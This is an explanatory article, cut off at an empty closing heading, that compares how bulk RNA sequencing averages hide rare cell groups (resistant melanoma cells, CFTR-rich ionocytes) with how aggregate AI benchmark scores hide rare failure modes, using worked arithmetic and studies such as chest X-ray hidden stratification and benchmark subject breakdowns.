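# Averages that hide rare groups: bulk and single-cell RNA sequencing compared with aggregate AI evaluation scores

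## What do bulk sequencing, single-cell sequencing and a benchmark score each measure?

RNA sequencing measures which genes are active in a biological sample, and how strongly. Bulk RNA sequencing measures the pooled RNA of many cells and gives one average value per gene. Single-cell RNA sequencing measures each cell's RNA separately and gives a value for each gene in each cell. Most tissue contains different kinds of cells, so a bulk average can look ordinary even when a small group, such as the few tumour cells that survive a drug, behaves differently from the rest.

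People who test artificial intelligence (AI) systems also work with averages. They usually report a model's performance on a test, or benchmark, as an aggregate score, which averages the results over all the questions or tasks. A model with a high score may still fail badly on some small class of requests. Biologists have spent more than fifteen years learning to find small groups inside mixtures, so their methods may help here, depending on what each kind of measurement records and leaves out.

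### Genes and expression

A gene is a stretch of DNA that holds the information for making a product, in most cases a protein. Humans have about 20,000 protein-coding genes, according to *Gene*, a glossary entry from the US National Human Genome Research Institute (NHGRI). To make a protein, a cell first copies the gene into messenger RNA (mRNA), a single-stranded molecule that carries the information out of the nucleus to the machinery that builds proteins, according to NHGRI's *Messenger RNA (mRNA)*. The expression level of a gene is how much of its product the cell makes, and NHGRI's *Gene Expression* likens it to a volume control. RNA sequencing estimates that level by counting RNA copies. This measure is indirect, because proteins carry out most of a cell's functions, but it covers nearly all genes at once.

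Nearly all cells in a body carry the same genes but differ in which ones they express. Some of these differences mark a cell type, a lasting identity such as neuron or liver cell. Others mark a cell state, a condition a cell can enter and leave, such as dividing or fighting an infection.

### A bulk experiment

The laboratory takes a piece of tissue, some blood or a dish of cultured cells, breaks the cells open together and extracts their RNA into one tube. Ribosomal RNA, a component of the protein-building machinery, is of no interest but makes up 80–90% of the total, while mRNA makes up only about 5%, according to Antoszewski, Chmielewska and colleagues (2025), in *Designing RNA sequencing experiments*. Technicians therefore remove the ribosomal RNA, or pull out the mRNA by the tail of repeated "A" letters that most mRNA molecules have. Enzymes then copy the RNA into complementary DNA (cDNA),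 because RNA degrades easily and standard sequencing machines read DNA.

*RNA Sequencing Technologies in Acute Lymphoblastic Leukemia* (Koutra, Evangelidis and colleagues, 2026) describes the rest of the workflow, which is much the same across laboratories. Technicians fragment the molecules, attach short known sequences that the machine needs, and make many copies. The machine returns millions of reads, each the sequence of one short fragment. For general profiling, 10–30 million reads per sample are usually enough. Software matches every read to its place in a reference genome and counts the reads for each gene. Analysts then correct the counts for the total number of reads. When they compare one gene with another, they also correct for the length of the RNA molecule, because longer molecules yield more fragments.

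The output is a table of genes by samples, and each sample's column is its bulk profile. Pooling the RNA of all the cells removes the record of which cell it came from, so each value is in effect a weighted average over the cells present, and quite different mixtures can give the same value for a gene. Golushko and Buzdin (2026), in *Integration of Bulk and Single-Cell RNA Sequencing Analyses in Biomedicine*, describe the practical difficulty this causes. If a gene's value is higher in diseased tissue than in healthy tissue, the cells may have raised their expression of the gene, the diseased sample may contain more cells of a type that always expresses it, or both. The change in that one gene does not show which. Deconvolution tries to recover some of the lost information by estimating the share of each cell type in a mixture from its bulk profile.

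### From one cell to thousands

The main obstacle to sequencing cells individually was the tiny amount of RNA in each. Svensson, Vento-Tormo and Teichmann (2017) report in *Exponential scaling of single-cell RNAseq in the last decade* that sequencing requires 0.1–1 microgram of total RNA and that one cell contains 1–50 picograms. A microgram is a million picograms, so by these figures a sample needs the RNA of at least 2,000 cells, and perhaps as many as a million.

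Researchers got around this by copying the material before sequencing it. In 1992 James Eberwine and colleagues measured a few chosen genes in single cells. In 2009 Fuchou Tang and colleagues were the first to sequence the transcriptome of a single cell, meaning all its mRNA, with no genes chosen in advance. They detected 5,270 more genes in a cell from an early mouse embryo than microarrays, the older technology, could.

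Early single-cell work studied a few valuable cells in depth. Svensson and colleagues date the shift toward measuring large numbers of cells to 2010, when Guo and colleagues measured 48 genes in more than 500 cells and could tell cell types apart without sorting the cells first. In 2011 Islam and colleagues gave each cell on a 96-well plate its own DNA tag so they could process all the cells together. Commercial chips that trapped up to 96 cells at a time followed.

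Two droplet methods then appeared in the same issue of the journal *Cell* in May 2015. *Highly parallel genome-wide expression profiling of individual cells using nanoliter droplets* (Macosko, Basu and colleagues, 2015) introduced Drop-seq. *Droplet barcoding for single cell transcriptomics applied to embryonic stem cells* (Klein, Mazutis and colleagues, 2015) introduced inDrop. Both handle thousands of cells in one experiment.

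### A droplet experiment

Drop-seq works as follows:

1. The laboratory separates the tissue into a suspension of loose cells.
2. A small device merges a stream of cells with a stream of microscopic beads, and oil breaks the flow into more than 100,000 droplets a minute. Most droplets lack a cell, a bead or both. The useful ones contain one of each.
3. The cell bursts inside its droplet and its mRNA sticks to the bead. Each bead has over 100 million short DNA strands on it for this purpose. All the strands on one bead share a 12-letter sequence, the cell barcode. Each strand also has an 8-letter tag of its own, which marks the individual mRNA molecule it catches.
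4. The laboratory breaks the droplets, collects the beads, and copies and sequences the material from thousands of cells together.
5. Software sorts the reads by cell barcode, matches them to genes, and counts each molecule tag once per gene and cell, however many copies of that molecule the laboratory made.

Makers build the barcodes by dividing a pool of beads into four lots, adding a different DNA letter to each lot, mixing the beads again and repeating. Twelve rounds give 4^12, or 16,777,216, possible barcodes, so two cells seldom share one. In inDrop the beads are soft gel, so they pack closely and almost always arrive one per droplet. Only about a tenth of the droplets contain a cell, so two cells rarely end up in the same droplet.

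The finished table has one entry for every gene in every cell. From 44,808 cells of the mouse retina, Macosko and colleagues distinguished 39 populations, each a cell type or a few closely related ones. They also distinguished cell states, placing 1,001 cultured cells in five phases of the cell division cycle. Klein and colleagues found a rare cell type that made up less than 1% of their mouse stem cells.

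Each row of such a table is incomplete, though, because the methods miss most of a cell's RNA molecules. In a test with known quantities, Drop-seq captured about 12.8% of the molecules and inDrop 7.1%. If a method catches each molecule with probability β, its chance of detecting a gene with n copies in the cell is 1 − (1 − β)^n. At inDrop's rate, a gene with ten copies goes undetected about half the time, while one with 45 copies is detected more than 95% of the time. Many zeros in the table are therefore genes that were present but missed. These gaps matter much less when many cells are averaged. When Macosko and colleagues averaged 550 cells and compared the result with bulk sequencing of the same culture, the two correlated at 0.90 on a logarithmic scale. Averaging the table thus gives something close to the bulk profile, but no calculation can recover the table from a bulk profile.

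### Why most samples still go through bulk sequencing

Bulk sequencing remains the usual choice for tissue samples, in large part because of cost. Pförtner, Briem and colleagues (2026), in *Increasing usable reads in RNA-seq protocols*, estimate that a bulk sample cost around $200 to prepare and sequence ten years ago. Sequencing now costs $10–20 per sample. Commercial preparation kits add $60–164, while protocols that tag samples early and pool them need less than $7 of reagents per sample. *Seq-ing answers*, a paper on a type of brain tumour, reports a higher cost for a complete hospital workflow, at a few hundred dollars per sample including analysis.

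Single-cell work costs more than bulk sequencing by any of these estimates. *PerturbPlan* uses 2025 prices of $0.086 per captured cell in a large batch, so 10,000 cells cost about $860 before sequencing. *scSemiProfiler* estimates a cost of $186,000 for a COVID-19 cohort of 124 samples, or $1,500 per sample.

Bulk samples are cheaper, so researchers can sequence more of them and detect more differences in gene expression. Antoszewski and colleagues report that experiments with three biological replicates (separate donors, animals or cultures) detect only 20–40% of the genes whose expression differs significantly between two conditions. With more than 20 replicates, the figure exceeds 85%. Greater sequencing depth also helps, because tens of millions of reads from one pooled sample reveal weakly expressed genes that a single-cell table records mostly as zeros.

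Bulk sequencing also works on samples that hospitals fixed in formalin and kept at room temperature for years, whereas most single-cell methods need fresh or carefully frozen material. Newer single-cell kits accept fixed tissue, but Golushko and Buzdin note that they detect only genes on a preset list. Large public collections of bulk profiles already exist, and researchers are unlikely to repeat all of that work with single-cell sequencing. One of these collections, the Genotype-Tissue Expression project, drew on up to 53 tissue sites in nearly 1,000 deceased donors, according to the US National Cancer Institute (NCI).

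### How a benchmark produces its number

An AI benchmark starts from a set of items, each of which is one question, task or scenario, such as a multiple-choice chemistry question or a faulty program to repair. The items represent a much larger body of possible requests, and whoever selects them decides how much each kind of request counts. A kind that makes up 1% of real use might make up 10% of the test or not appear at all, and the score does not show how common each kind is in real use.

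The evaluator then has the model attempt each item. A run is one graded attempt by a model at one item. Its output may be a single letter or several hours of work with hundreds of commands. Models usually generate output partly at random, so another run at the same item can end differently, and an evaluator who does only one run per item won't see that variation.

An answer key, a test program, a human judge or another model then converts the output into a numerical grade, often 1 for a pass and 0 for a fail. This step discards most of the detail. A run in which the model got the date format wrong and a run in which it deleted the user's files both score 0. A run that reached the right answer by a dangerous shortcut scores 1.

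Last, the evaluator averages. With N items and K runs at each, and with g(i,k) as the grade of run k at item i, the usual aggregate score is

score = (1 / NK) × the sum of all g(i,k).

A benchmark score averaged over items and runs doesn't show which items the model failed, or whether it fails one item every time or several items occasionally. If a model scores 97% on a medical test of 1,000 items, each run once, the 30 failures could be unrelated mistakes, or they could be every item that asked for a child's dose of a medicine.

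An evaluator often still has the item-level detail behind a benchmark score, whereas pooling RNA in a tube loses the information about which cell each molecule came from. Evaluators who keep the grades of several models can arrange them in a response matrix, a table with models as rows and items as columns. The models' outputs contain far more detail, if anyone has saved them. A reader who sees only the published score has neither the grades nor the outputs.

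### The proposed correspondence

Set side by side, the two fields suggest these pairs:

| Sequencing | AI evaluation | What they have in common |
|---|---|---|
| Tissue | Workload: all the requests a model handles in some use | A mixture whose make-up is unknown |
| Cell | Run | The unit that one can examine singly |
| Cell type | Failure mode: a recurring way in which a model goes wrong, with a describable trigger or form | A group whose members resemble one another |
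| Bulk profile | Aggregate score | An average over the mixture |

This is a hypothesis to test. Its weakest part is the comparison between cell types and failure modes, since model outputs may not fall into distinct types. The biologists' methods would carry over only if failed runs were similar enough to form groups and those groups were detectable in data that evaluators can collect.

The last row of the table also omits a large difference in size. A bulk profile contains thousands of numbers, one per gene, while an aggregate score is a single number. Each cell type has its own pattern across many genes, so an analyst can use thousands of measurements to estimate the shares of ten cell types. A benchmark score of 97% would be the same whether the missing 3% came from one failure mode at 3% or thirty at 0.1% each. A closer counterpart to a bulk profile would be a long list of averages from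 the same workload, each for a different property of the runs.

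## When does an average hide a rare group?

Bulk profiles and aggregate scores are both averages over mixtures, so one equation gives the contribution of a small group to either. Divide the mixture into groups that do not overlap. If group k has a share p(k) of the cells or runs, and its members have a mean value of m(k), then

average = p(1)m(1) + p(2)m(2) + … + p(K)m(K),

where the shares add up to 1. In sequencing, m(k) is the mean number of RNA copies of one gene in cells of type k. In a benchmark, it is the pass rate on a slice, a subset of items or requests that share some property. Sequencing adds a complication. Once analysts correct for the total number of reads, a cell with twice as much RNA as its neighbours counts about twice, so the shares are really shares of RNA.

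For one rare group with share p, and everything else lumped together as "rest", the equation becomes

average = m(rest) + p × (m(rare) − m(rest)).

The second term, the rare group's share multiplied by its difference from the rest, is the group's whole effect on the average. Someone who sees only the average knows neither factor. If the product is smaller than the measurement noise, the group cannot be detected from the average. If the difference is large enough to make up for the tiny share, the group can supply much of the average, but the average does not show which cells or runs are responsible. If several groups differ from the majority, a positive term can offset a negative one.

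### Too small to move the average

Vemurafenib, a drug for the skin cancer melanoma, blocks a mutated form of the protein BRAF. It nearly eradicates tumours, but a few cells become resistant. In *Rare cell variability and drug-induced reprogramming as a mode of cancer drug resistance*, Shaffer, Dunagin and colleagues (2017) investigated whether those cells already differed from their neighbours before treatment.

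The researchers began with bulk sequencing of melanoma cells grown from patients' tumours. In one cell line, resistant colonies expressed 1,456 genes more strongly than untreated cells did. Average expression of these marker genes in untreated cultures was low, which could mean that every cell expressed them weakly or that a few cells expressed them strongly. To find out which, the researchers used RNA FISH, in which fluorescent probes stick to the mRNA of a chosen gene so that single molecules can be counted under a microscope. Before any exposure to the drug, between 1 in 50 and 1 in 500 cells expressed resistance genes at high levels. Of 8,672 cells, 13 had high levels of six markers at once and two had high levels of eight.

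The equation shows why this was not visible in the bulk data. Suppose one cell in 500 has 20 times as many copies of a gene as each of the others. The average for the culture then rises by 19/500, or 3.8%, well below the differences that a bulk experiment with a few replicates usually detects.

These few cells were much more likely than others to form drug-resistant colonies. Shaffer and colleagues sorted live cells by the amount of one marker, EGFR, on their surface and kept the top 0.02–0.2%. After three weeks of vemurafenib, the selected cells had produced 7.9 times as many resistant colonies as an unselected mixture. In another experiment, they sorted cells by two markers and found that cells high in both produced 36 colonies, cells high in only one produced 11 or 12, and cells high in neither produced 2.

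Cells entered and left the group, so it was a cell state. After the researchers grew the selected cells for a week without the drug, the cells lost most of their advantage. The ratio of colonies fell from about 13 (a very imprecise figure) to 1.2. A second test supported this. The team grew dozens of cultures, each from a single cell, and then added the drug. If cells passed the trait on to their descendants, a few cultures in which it had arisen early should have contained huge numbers of resistant cells, but none did.

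The drug made the change permanent. Before treatment, the primed cells expressed only 72 of the 1,456 marker genes at close to the level of resistant cells. After one week in the drug, 600 genes exceeded 80% of that level, and after four weeks 966 did. Meanwhile, most of the other cells had stopped growing, so descendants of a group that had made up well under 1% of the culture came to dominate it. The earlier bulk average was accurate for the culture as a whole but was little use for predicting which cells would outlast the treatment.

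The same arithmetic applies to a benchmark. Suppose a model succeeds on 90% of requests, and a new version gets worse only on dosing questions about one uncommon medicine, which make up 0.1% of requests. If success on those questions falls from 90% to 40%, the overall score falls by 0.001 × 50 = 0.05 percentage points, from 90.00% to 89.95%.

A test of 1,000 items, drawn at random from the workload, cannot detect that. Its standard error, the typical size of the error due to chance in the choice of items, is √(0.9 × 0.1 / 1,000), or about 0.95 points. This is 19 times the shift. For two standard errors to equal 0.05 points, the evaluator would need

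N = (0.9 × 0.1) / 0.00025² = 1,440,000 items,

even if the old version's score were known exactly. An evaluator who already suspects the slice can instead draw 100 items from it alone. The expected number of passes drops from 90 to 40, with a standard error of about 5, so the change is plain.

Running both versions on the same items reduces the noise, because an unusually hard or easy set of items then affects both scores alike. In the best case, if the only changes are passes that become failures inside the slice, about 8,000 items would be enough, though the evaluator would see only about four changed results. In practice, results vary from run to run, so many items outside the slice would also change from pass to fail or back, and the four would be hard to pick out.

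### A rare group that supplies most of the average

A small group can also have a very large effect on an average and still go unnoticed. A clear example comes from cystic fibrosis, an inherited disease in which thick mucus and repeated infections damage the lungs. It is caused by a faulty *CFTR* gene (written *Cftr* in mice). The healthy gene encodes a channel that lets chloride cross cell membranes. Water follows the chloride, so the channel helps control the thin layer of liquid on the airway surface. Researchers knew that the airway lining expressed the gene, and some had proposed that ciliated cells, whose moving hairs sweep mucus out of the lungs, accounted for most of its expression in the larger airways.

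In August 2018, two teams independently reported a different source in the same issue of *Nature*. Montoro, Haber and colleagues (2018), in *A revised airway epithelial hierarchy includes CFTR-expressing ionocytes*, used droplet sequencing on 7,193 cells from the windpipes of six mice. The cells formed seven clusters, six of which matched known cell types. The seventh had 26 cells, and one mouse contributed none of them. These cells resembled ionocytes, which occur in the skin of frogs and fish, so the team named them pulmonary ionocytes. Plasschaert, Žilionis and colleagues (2018), in *A single cell atlas of the tracheal epithelium reveals the CFTR-rich pulmonary ionocyte*, found the same cell type in mice and in cultured human airway cells.

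Ionocytes made up 0.42% of the mouse cells that Montoro and colleagues sequenced, yet they contained 54.4% of all the *Cftr* transcripts (RNA copies) detected. The far more numerous ciliated cells contained 1.5%. On average, an ionocyte had about 130 times as many *Cftr* transcripts as the average across all cells (54.4 / 0.42), and about 280 times as many as the average across the other cells, which shared the remaining 45.6%.

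Two further experiments are consistent with this. When the team isolated ionocytes and measured *Cftr* by a different method, the level was 158 times that of the airway lining as a whole. They also grew airway lining from mice without *Foxi1*, a gene that switches on the ionocyte's characteristic genes, and *Cftr* expression in that lining was 87.6% lower than normal.

Bulk sequencing of a mouse windpipe would therefore have measured the ionocytes' *Cftr*, which was more than half of the total, but it could not have shown which cells the *Cftr* came from. An analyst would get the same average of one copy per cell whether every cell had one copy or one cell out of 240 had 240 copies and the others had none.

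The finding held only partly in humans. Okuda, Dang and colleagues (2021), in *Secretory Cells Dominate Airway CFTR Expression and Function in Human Airway Superficial Epithelia*, sequenced freshly isolated cells from large and small human airways. Ionocytes again had the highest expression per cell, but secretory cells, which are far more common and release mucus and protective proteins, accounted for most of the *CFTR* expression, especially in the small airways. Basal cells, the stem cells of the airway lining, contributed the second-largest share.

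Part of the disagreement may come from differing estimates of how common ionocytes are. A group's contribution to the average is its share times its mean. Lei, Traore and colleagues (2023), in *CFTR-rich ionocytes mediate chloride absorption across airway epithelia*, estimate that ionocytes are about 1% of airway lining cells, while secretory cells are more than 10% and have about a tenth as many *CFTR* transcripts each. At exactly 1% and 10%, the two types would contribute equally. Tümmler (2023), in *Puzzle resolved*, puts ionocytes at only about 0.3% of the cells in the conducting airways. At that share, secretory cells would contribute more than three times as much as ionocytes. In the nose, ionocytes could contribute more, since *Ionocytes and CFTR Chloride Channel Expression in Normal and Cystic Fibrosis Nasal and Bronchial Epithelial Cells* reports about 3% ionocytes in nasal samples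 and very few in the bronchi. Because ionocytes are so rare and have so many transcripts each, small differences in where and how researchers sample can change which cell type contributes more.

### Effects that cancel

Transcript counts do not measure CFTR activity, and the early results on activity also conflicted. Plasschaert and colleagues compared cultures from seven human donors and found that CFTR activity rose with the number of ionocytes (a correlation of 0.83). Okuda and colleagues found that chloride secretion in their cultures correlated with the density of secretory cells and was unrelated to ionocyte density.

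Lei and colleagues expected ionocytes to secrete chloride and so add liquid to the airway surface. They used a virus to raise the activity of *FOXI1*, the human form of *Foxi1*, in cultured human airway cells. This increased the number of ionocytes, but the volume of surface liquid fell. When they disrupted *FOXI1*, which removed ionocytes, the volume rose. Neither change made much difference in cells from people with cystic fibrosis, which lack working CFTR channels, so the effect depended on CFTR.

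The CFTR gene helps ionocytes remove liquid from the airway and secretory cells add it, because the two cell types move chloride differently across the side that faces the body. Ionocytes have CFTR on the side that faces the air and a second kind of chloride channel, which needs a protein called barttin, on the body side, so chloride can pass straight through the cell. The airway lining continually absorbs sodium, which sets up a voltage that pulls chloride inward, and water follows. Secretory cells lack the second channel. They take up chloride from the body side with a transporter and release it through CFTR into the airway.

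For a quantity such as net liquid flow, the two terms in the mixture equation have opposite signs. A net flow near zero could mean that neither cell type moves much liquid, or that both move a lot in opposite directions. Lei and colleagues suggest that this explains some puzzling older experiments, in which researchers opened CFTR channels with a chemical signal. On average the lining absorbed more liquid, but tissue from some donors secreted more, perhaps because those donors had few ionocytes.

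Later work supports this division of labour. *IL-13 induces loss of CFTR in ionocytes and reduces airway epithelial fluid absorption* reports that airway cultures secrete liquid when exposed to IL-13, an immune signal, and that extra ionocytes limited this secretion. In a conference abstract on chloride secretion in the human airway, Srivastava, Attar and colleagues (2026) describe removing each cell type in turn from cultures of airway cells. Without ionocytes, the passive inward flow of chloride disappeared, while the current from active secretion stayed about the same (12.4 units against 12.3). The drug DAPT, which blocks a signal that some secretory cells need, cut the secretion current to 2.8 but left the inward flow intact.

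The DAPT result also weakens one of the original arguments for ionocytes. Plasschaert and colleagues found that the same drug reduced both the number of ionocytes and the CFTR current in their cultures, and took this as evidence that ionocytes produced the current. In the newer cultures, the drug did not significantly reduce the number of ionocytes, but it did reduce a subset of secretory cells that made up only about 1% of the lining. This second rare group may therefore be responsible for much of the secretion. The evidence is limited to six cultures, and Lei and colleagues accept that ionocytes might secrete chloride under some conditions.

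This question affects which cells a gene therapy for cystic fibrosis should target. A therapy aimed at the cells with the most CFTR would go to ionocytes. But people with Bartter syndrome, who have mutations in barttin or in the channels that depend on it, do not develop the lung disease of cystic fibrosis. Tümmler concludes that a cure for the lungs may not need to restore absorption by ionocytes, and that therapies could target secretory and basal cells instead.

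An update to an AI model can produce the same kind of cancellation. If the success rate rises by half a percentage point on 99% of requests and falls by 49.5 points on the other 1%, the average score does not change. A larger test would eventually help with the dosing questions, but not here, because the true difference between the two averages is zero. Only separate results for different groups of requests would show the change.

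### Comparing averages of different mixtures

So far the shares have stayed fixed during each comparison. When they differ between the two sides, an average can point in the wrong direction. Suppose that a company uses two models, and its staff send most of the difficult requests to model A because they trust it more:

| | Routine requests passed | Difficult requests passed | All requests passed |
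|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 95 of 100 (95%) | 630 of 900 (70%) | 725 of 1,000 (72.5%) |
| Model B | 810 of 900 (90%) | 60 of 100 (60%) | 870 of 1,000 (87%) |

Model A is better than Model B at both routine and difficult requests, but its overall pass rate is 14.5 points lower. This is Simpson's paradox. The models received different mixes of routine and difficult requests, so their overall rates reflect the difficulty of the requests as well as the quality of the models. If each model received half of each kind, A would score 82.5% and B 75%.

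If a benchmark gives every model the same items and counts every result, this reversal cannot occur between models, because a model that does better on every slice must have the higher average. The risk is greater when scores come from records of real use or from two editions of a test, or when evaluators leave out runs that crashed or timed out and one model crashes more often on hard items.

The bulk average for a tissue sample can also rise while expression falls in every group of cells. Suppose immune cells average 100 RNA copies of a gene per cell and other cells average 10. Inflammation raises the immune cells' share from 5% to 30%, while expression falls by a fifth in both groups. The bulk average still roughly doubles, from 14.5 to 29.6 copies per cell.

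Which figure to use depends on the question. A biologist who wants to know how inflammation affects gene activity inside a cell should compare immune cells with immune cells. If the question is how much of the RNA the tissue contains, the doubled average is correct, because the arrival of immune cells is part of what inflammation does. For the two AI models, the fair comparison is within each kind of request, because the staff's habits caused the difference in shares. A reader could not tell this from the table alone, since it does not record why model A received more of the difficult work.

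### Weighting failures by severity

Pass rates differ from gene expression in one important way. A cell can have hundreds of times as many copies of a gene as its neighbours, which is how ionocytes could supply most of an average. A grade can only run from 0 to 1, so a slice that makes up 0.42% of requests can never move a pass rate by more than 0.42 points, however badly the model does on it. This limit is reasonable if all failures are about equally bad. If some are far worse than others, evaluators can weight each failure by its severity:

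expected harm per request = the sum over slices of share × failure rate × harm per failure.

Suppose the dosing slice is again 0.1% of requests, but failures are weighted by harm, with an ordinary failure counting as 1 unit and a wrong dose as 1,000. Per 1,000 requests, ordinary failures cause about 100 units of harm. The single dosing request causes an expected 100 units if the model fails 10% of the time, and 600 if it fails 60% of the time. That increase in the dosing failure rate raises total harm from about 200 units to about 700, of which dosing causes 600, but lowers the pass rate by only 0.05 percentage points.

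The result depends heavily on the choice of weights, though. If a wrong dose counts as 10 units instead of 1,000, total harm rises by only about 5%. Experts in the application, such as pharmacists in this case, may disagree about the right weight, so an evaluator should publish the weights and the failure rate for each slice alongside the total.

Weighting also does not improve poor data. A random test of 1,000 items contains one dosing question on average, and the result of that one question would move the estimate by 1,000 units. Enrichment, which means deliberately sampling more of a rare group than its natural share, gives a far steadier estimate. With 100 dosing questions, the expected harm from the slice after the update is about 600 units, give or take 50. The evaluator must then multiply by the slice's true share of requests, which must come from usage records. If that share is wrong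 by a factor of two, the estimate of harm from the slice is too.

### When the plain average is the right quantity

Many questions are about totals, and an average is enough to answer them. If a company expects 10,000 support requests next month and its model resolves 90% of such requests, it can plan for about 1,000 that need a person, whichever slices they come from. A biologist who wants to know how much *CFTR* RNA a piece of airway contains needs only the bulk value.

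An aggregate score can serve in this way only if the test contains each kind of request in about the proportion that occurs in use. The failures should also be similarly serious, so that extra successes in one place can make up for failures in another. A company can reasonably accept a few more clumsy summaries in return for many more correct invoices, but correct invoices could not offset a fatal dosing error. A patient who always asks about the same medicine gets the success rate for questions about that medicine, whatever the average is.

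The proportions also have to stay roughly constant. In the melanoma cultures, the drug changed them within weeks because it held back most of the cells and spared the primed ones. People who want an AI model to break its rules may find a type of request on which it fails and send many more like it, so a type that made up 0.1% of requests during testing may make up a much larger share in use.

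## What failures have aggregate AI scores concealed?

The AI failures in the examples so far have been hypothetical, but researchers have documented real ones in models that read X-rays, in language models, and in agents, which are language models that use software tools to carry out tasks.

### X-ray models that missed the urgent cases

A collapsed lung, or pneumothorax, occurs when air leaks into the space around the lung. Doctors often treat it with a chest drain, a tube that lets the air out. Oakden-Rayner, Carneiro and colleagues (2019), in *Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging*, examined an AI model for detecting pneumothorax and other conditions in a public collection of 112,120 chest X-rays. A radiologist reviewed the model's mistakes and noticed that many of the missed cases had no drain. The team then recorded whether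 each pneumothorax image in the test set showed a drain.

The model's AUC is the probability that it gives a randomly chosen X-ray with the condition a higher score than a randomly chosen one without it. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect model scores 1. The AUC was 0.87 for all pneumothorax cases, 0.94 for patients with a drain and 0.77 for those without. The model had apparently learned to use the drain as a sign of the disease. About 80% of the pneumothorax images showed a drain, so the overall AUC mostly reflected these easier cases.

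Patients with a drain are already being treated and are at much lower risk, while an untreated collapsed lung can be fatal. A hospital would want the model mainly to find collapsed lungs that nobody has noticed yet, and the relevant AUC is 0.77.

Oakden-Rayner and colleagues call this problem hidden stratification, in which a labelled category contains distinct unlabelled groups and a model may do much worse on some of them. They found it in a hip fracture model too. That model detected 98.1% of 643 fractures, but only 91.1% of the 81 fractures through the neck of the thigh bone and 90.0% of the 38 that were hard to see. These percentages imply about 12 missed fractures, about seven of them in the neck of the bone, although such fractures made up only 13% of the total. Few cases were missed, so the exact rates are uncertain, but the differences from the overall rate were statistically significant.

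A group with poor results is not always rare or important. In a collection of bone and joint X-rays, the AUC was 0.91 for abnormalities in general but 0.76 for degenerative joint disease, which accounted for 43% of the abnormal images. Part of the problem was that the labels marked only 60% of the degenerative cases as abnormal. The researchers thought the gap was unlikely to harm patients, because the disease is seldom an urgent or unexpected finding.

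Hospitals often check a model for weak spots by splitting its results by attributes in their records, such as age or sex. That would not have exposed the chest drain problem, because the collection had no label for drains. *Revealing Hidden Failure Modes in Chest X-ray Classification via Spectral Domain Analysis* (2026) also criticizes this practice, because clinical records often omit image properties that can cause failures. *Beyond Metadata* (2026) notes that the groups on which medical models fail do not always match the information developers have. Finding groups that the records don't identify requires someone to examine the errors or use software that searches for groups automatically.

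Programs that label cell types from sequencing data run a similar risk. A program that mislabelled all 26 ionocytes among the 7,193 mouse windpipe cells but labelled every other cell correctly would still be 99.6% accurate.

### Similar totals, different strengths

Language model benchmarks mix many subjects in different proportions. *Benchmarks Are Not Atomic* (2025) introduces BenchHub, a collection of 54 benchmarks with about 839,000 items in ten languages. Software labels each item by subject, by required skill and by whether it depends on knowledge of a particular culture. More than half the items in MMLU, a widely used test of general knowledge, concern the humanities and social sciences. In KMMLU, a Korean test in the same style, 76.1% of items concern science, technology, engineering or mathematics. A model's scores on the two tests may therefore differ because of the subjects as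 well as the language.

BenchHub tested 15 models on about 33,000 English items and compared pairs whose overall accuracies were within 5 percentage points of each other. The median gap in overall accuracy was 1.24 points. For each pair, BenchHub also averaged the gaps across subjects, ignoring which model was ahead. This average had a median of 4.70 points and a maximum of 8.46. In a typical pair, then, each model led in some subjects and trailed in others, and the differences largely cancelled in the overall score.

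For a company that needs a model for one subject, the model with the higher total score may be the worse choice. These results are weak evidence about rare, serious failures, because the categories are broad and differences of about five points are modest. The software's subject labels matched a validation set only 87.1% of the time, which probably obscures some real differences.

### How evenly do models perform across a benchmark?

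Uzunoğlu, Li and Khashabi (2025), in *The Flaw of Averages*, propose a single number, HARMONY, for how well an average represents the parts of a benchmark. They calculated it for 36 models on 19 multiple-choice benchmarks. First, software groups the items for which a model predicts similar answers, so the groups can differ from model to model. Let group i hold a share w(i) of the items, let the model's accuracy on it be a(i), and let μ be the overall accuracy. Each group then receives a weight

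p(i), proportional to w(i) × exp(−((a(i) − μ) / b)²),

where b depends on how widely the group accuracies typically vary. A group's weight therefore shrinks quickly as its accuracy departs from the average in either direction. The weights add up to 1, and with k groups,

HARMONY = −(1 / log k) × the sum of all p(i) log p(i).

The result is 1 if all the groups are equally large and the model is equally accurate on each. It approaches 0 if one group has almost all the weight, either because it contains most of the items or because accuracy on the other groups is far from the average.

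To test whether HARMONY mattered in practice, Uzunoğlu and colleagues removed items that were very similar to others, removing more from benchmarks with low HARMONY. Scores on those benchmarks often changed by statistically significant amounts. One of them was PubMedQA, a set of questions about biomedical research, where scores depended partly on how many near-duplicates the benchmark included.

Other benchmarks, such as the yes-or-no question set BoolQ, had high HARMONY, and their scores stayed stable in the removal test. Their averages represented the groups reasonably well. The test isn't quite a fair comparison, though, because the researchers removed fewer items from the benchmarks with high HARMONY.

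An average can also hide an improvement. Uzunoğlu and colleagues followed two versions of the OLMo 2 model through training. HARMONY dipped and then rose steadily as the models' performance became more even across groups of items, but overall accuracy changed only slightly.

HARMONY is poorly suited to finding rare groups, however, because it weights each group by its size. Suppose a benchmark has nine groups with 11% of the items each and a tenth group with 1%. If a model gets 90% of the items right in every group, HARMONY is 0.969. If it instead gets every item in the small group wrong, HARMONY falls only to 0.954, and total accuracy falls only from 90% to 89.1%.

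### What a correlation between scores can and cannot support

Models that do well in one area tend to do well in others, which is the best argument for relying on averages. The BenchHub results offer some evidence of this. Only 29.5% of model pairs swapped places between the science ranking and the art and sports ranking, whereas about half would have if the rankings were unrelated. The total score is therefore a useful but far from perfect guide to which model is better.

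But a correlation shows only that models keep roughly the same order. A weakness they all share leaves that order unchanged, however serious it is. *Long-Tail Knowledge in Large Language Models* (Badhe, Shah and Kathrotia, 2026) surveys research on knowledge that seldom appears in training data, and describes several apparent weaknesses of this sort. Language models do well on common medical conditions, for instance, but in one study open-source models failed to identify about 60% of rare diseases even when the prompt included the relevant symptoms. Some models also do well on bar exams but invent answers about local statutes or the procedures of lower courts.

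Two measures can also rise together while giving very different impressions of a model's ability. *Frontier AI performance across the business disciplines* (2026) tested four successive OpenAI models on 615 business questions. From GPT-4 Turbo to GPT-5.4, the average score with partial credit rose from 63.9% to 87.2%, and the share of questions answered completely rose from 13.2% to 47.6%. Either measure would have ranked the models correctly, but GPT-5.4, with its average of 87.2%, still failed to give a complete answer to more than half the questions.

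The gap can be wider for agents, because one mistake early in a long task may spoil everything after it. An agent that gets each step right 97% of the time, independently of the others, completes a 20-step task only 54% of the time. *Beyond the Leaderboard* (Albayaydh, Zhao and Flechais, 2026) reviewed 27 papers on agent failures and found that good results on sub-tasks did not reliably lead to success on whole tasks. The failures it catalogued include tool calls with wrong settings, plans that ignore a constraint, and mistakes that accumulate as the record of earlier work grows.

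### Upgrades that make some answers worse

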